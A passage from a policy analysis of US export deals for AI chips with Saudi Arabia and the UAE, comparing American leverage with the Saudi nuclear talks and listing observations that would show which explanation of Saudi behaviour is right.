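These advantages matter only if Washington is willing to use them. It had advantages in the nuclear talks too, since Riyadh said it preferred American reactors and badly wanted American protection. Riyadh still held out from 2012 until a president dropped both conditions.

The terms Riyadh accepted may therefore reveal more about the Trump administration than about Saudi Arabia. By the end, Washington was asking only for terms it expected to get. Nobody knows whether Riyadh would have accepted stricter terms from a president willing to leave office without an agreement.

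Washington has commercial motives for selling chips too. Bank of America estimated that American companies would earn $15 billion to $20 billion over several years by supplying Saudi Arabia with AI processors, Ynet reported. In August 2025, Trump said he would license some chip sales to China if Nvidia and AMD gave the government 15% of the revenue. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that "pay-to-export" arrangements like this one weaken American leverage and make technology transfers with little oversight seem normal. On November 20, 2026, four days after AP reported the new limits on Chinese remote access, the Arab News headline *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* suggested that Washington was still willing to sell to China directly.

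The US government has also used its control over chips to obtain investment. Just Security writes that the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales to the UAE only after pressing the country to fulfill its investment pledges. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware described planned rules that would tie large purchases of American chips to building infrastructure in the United States. A buyer that has met such a demand can reasonably resist a further demand for an intrusive audit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that large investment pledges often include projects already under way, so the United States may be giving up security conditions for money it would have received anyway.

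The recent UAE chip deal is the strongest reason for doubt. Abu Dhabi reached a preliminary agreement in May 2025 and, after months of delays, got an exemption for its government and certain companies in July 2026. Before that, only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42. Just Security writes that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions attached to the earlier shipments, and that the UAE made no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The US had about as much leverage over chips then as it is ever likely to have, but it gave up many of its conditions after fourteen months, compared with the thirteen years it had held out in the Saudi nuclear talks.

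### Equal treatment with the UAE

In the nuclear talks, comparisons with the UAE favored the American side, because the UAE had accepted the gold standard. Representative Brad Sherman still argued in July 2026 that Congress should approve the Saudi agreement only if it had "the same gold-standard safeguards as our deal with the UAE", according to WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*. For chips, the same comparison favors Riyadh. Washington gave Humain and G42 identical allowances in November 2025, but eight months later G42 no longer needed a license and Humain still did.

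Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and doubts that Washington can keep favoring it. Saudi Arabia has no published promise of equal terms on chips comparable to the UAE's written assurance on nuclear cooperation. But American companies may argue for equal terms. The UAE exemption covers Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*), and both also plan data centers in Saudi Arabia. They can install advanced chips in Abu Dhabi without a license but need one for Riyadh, which gives them a reason to lobby.

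Washington could use the comparison to its advantage by telling Riyadh to build export controls like the UAE's. The exemption also leaves Washington some control. According to the Federal Register notice, companies must apply for approval, the commerce secretary is to decide within 30 days, and approved companies remain subject to separate rules on prohibited uses and users.

An offer like this would test the sovereignty explanation, because a national export control law applies to the whole country. Riyadh might still find it easier to accept than the Additional Protocol, since Saudi officials would enforce it. Washington would lose leverage if it gave Saudi Arabia the exemption first and asked for the law later. Riyadh could also argue that it has earned the exemption in other ways, as the UAE partly did through its wartime help and investments.

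### Chips as part of a larger package

Washington already negotiates chip sales alongside other issues. The May 2025 AI agreement with Saudi Arabia was part of a $600 billion economic package, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. In November, the chip approval, the F-35 promise and the nuclear declaration all came during the same visit. Linking many issues has both benefits and drawbacks, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note, and which are greater depends on the condition.

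Audits and location checks would probably be weaker if chips were sold as part of a larger package. If chips are sold separately, the Commerce Department can respond to a missed audit by withholding the next shipment, which is a proportionate penalty. If the deal also includes fighter jets and reactors, officials in other departments will worry that a dispute over an audit might harm their part of it. Riyadh would know this and have less reason to fear the penalty.

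Washington might get a stronger ban on Chinese hardware by negotiating jet and chip sales as a package. It has reason to worry about Chinese equipment near both American jets and American chips, and Riyadh might give up more of that equipment for both than for either alone. But negotiators might seek a sweeping promise covering the whole kingdom and get a vague one, whereas a separate chip license could set a precise rule for one building.

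A training limit might also be easier to get as part of a larger bargain, because Riyadh would want something in return for restricting its ambitions. But Washington would be using its influence to get a limit that some American companies don't want either.

Demanding that Saudi Arabia recognize Israel makes sense only as part of a larger package, because chips alone are not worth enough to Riyadh. But the largest package Washington ever discussed did not secure recognition, and Washington has less left to offer now that it has approved the jets, the nuclear agreement and the first chips separately. Making recognition a condition of a chip license would also put the technical conditions at risk. If Riyadh refused and Washington dropped the demand to save the sale, Saudi negotiators would have reason to think the audits were negotiable too.

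Wright promised a nuclear agreement early, which made it harder for Washington to walk away. Trump repeated the mistake with chips when he announced the Gulf deals in May 2025. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* pointed out that the administration had not disclosed, and perhaps had not decided, much of what the deals would contain.

### How to tell which explanation is right

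A published license for Humain would help but would not be enough. If it required audits but no nationwide promises, Riyadh might have refused the promises, or Washington might never have asked for them. A case in which both governments' positions became known would be more useful evidence.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Riyadh accepts audits of Humain but refuses a nationwide limit on Chinese AI equipment | It objects to nationwide obligations as such |
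| Riyadh accepts the nationwide limit but still refuses the Additional Protocol | Its nuclear refusal was mainly a hedge |
| Riyadh adopts the Additional Protocol in return for an enrichment plant | Its nuclear refusal was mainly a bargaining position |
| Riyadh refuses even audits of a single data center | The prediction about site-level conditions is wrong |
| Washington exempts Humain without asking for better Saudi export controls | American priorities matter more than Saudi objections |
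| Commerce withholds chips after a violation and Humain then complies | Repeat purchases give Washington leverage it lacked on nuclear matters |

None of these would be conclusive alone. For example, Riyadh might accept a nationwide limit on Chinese equipment simply because it prefers American products, and its acceptance would then reveal little about its nuclear motives.

The UAE will provide an earlier test of whether Washington enforces its chip conditions. G42's exemption is due to expire on April 6, 2027, and Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. If G42 has not made that change by then and Washington extends the exemption anyway, Riyadh will have good reason to expect that it can wait out conditions on chips too.
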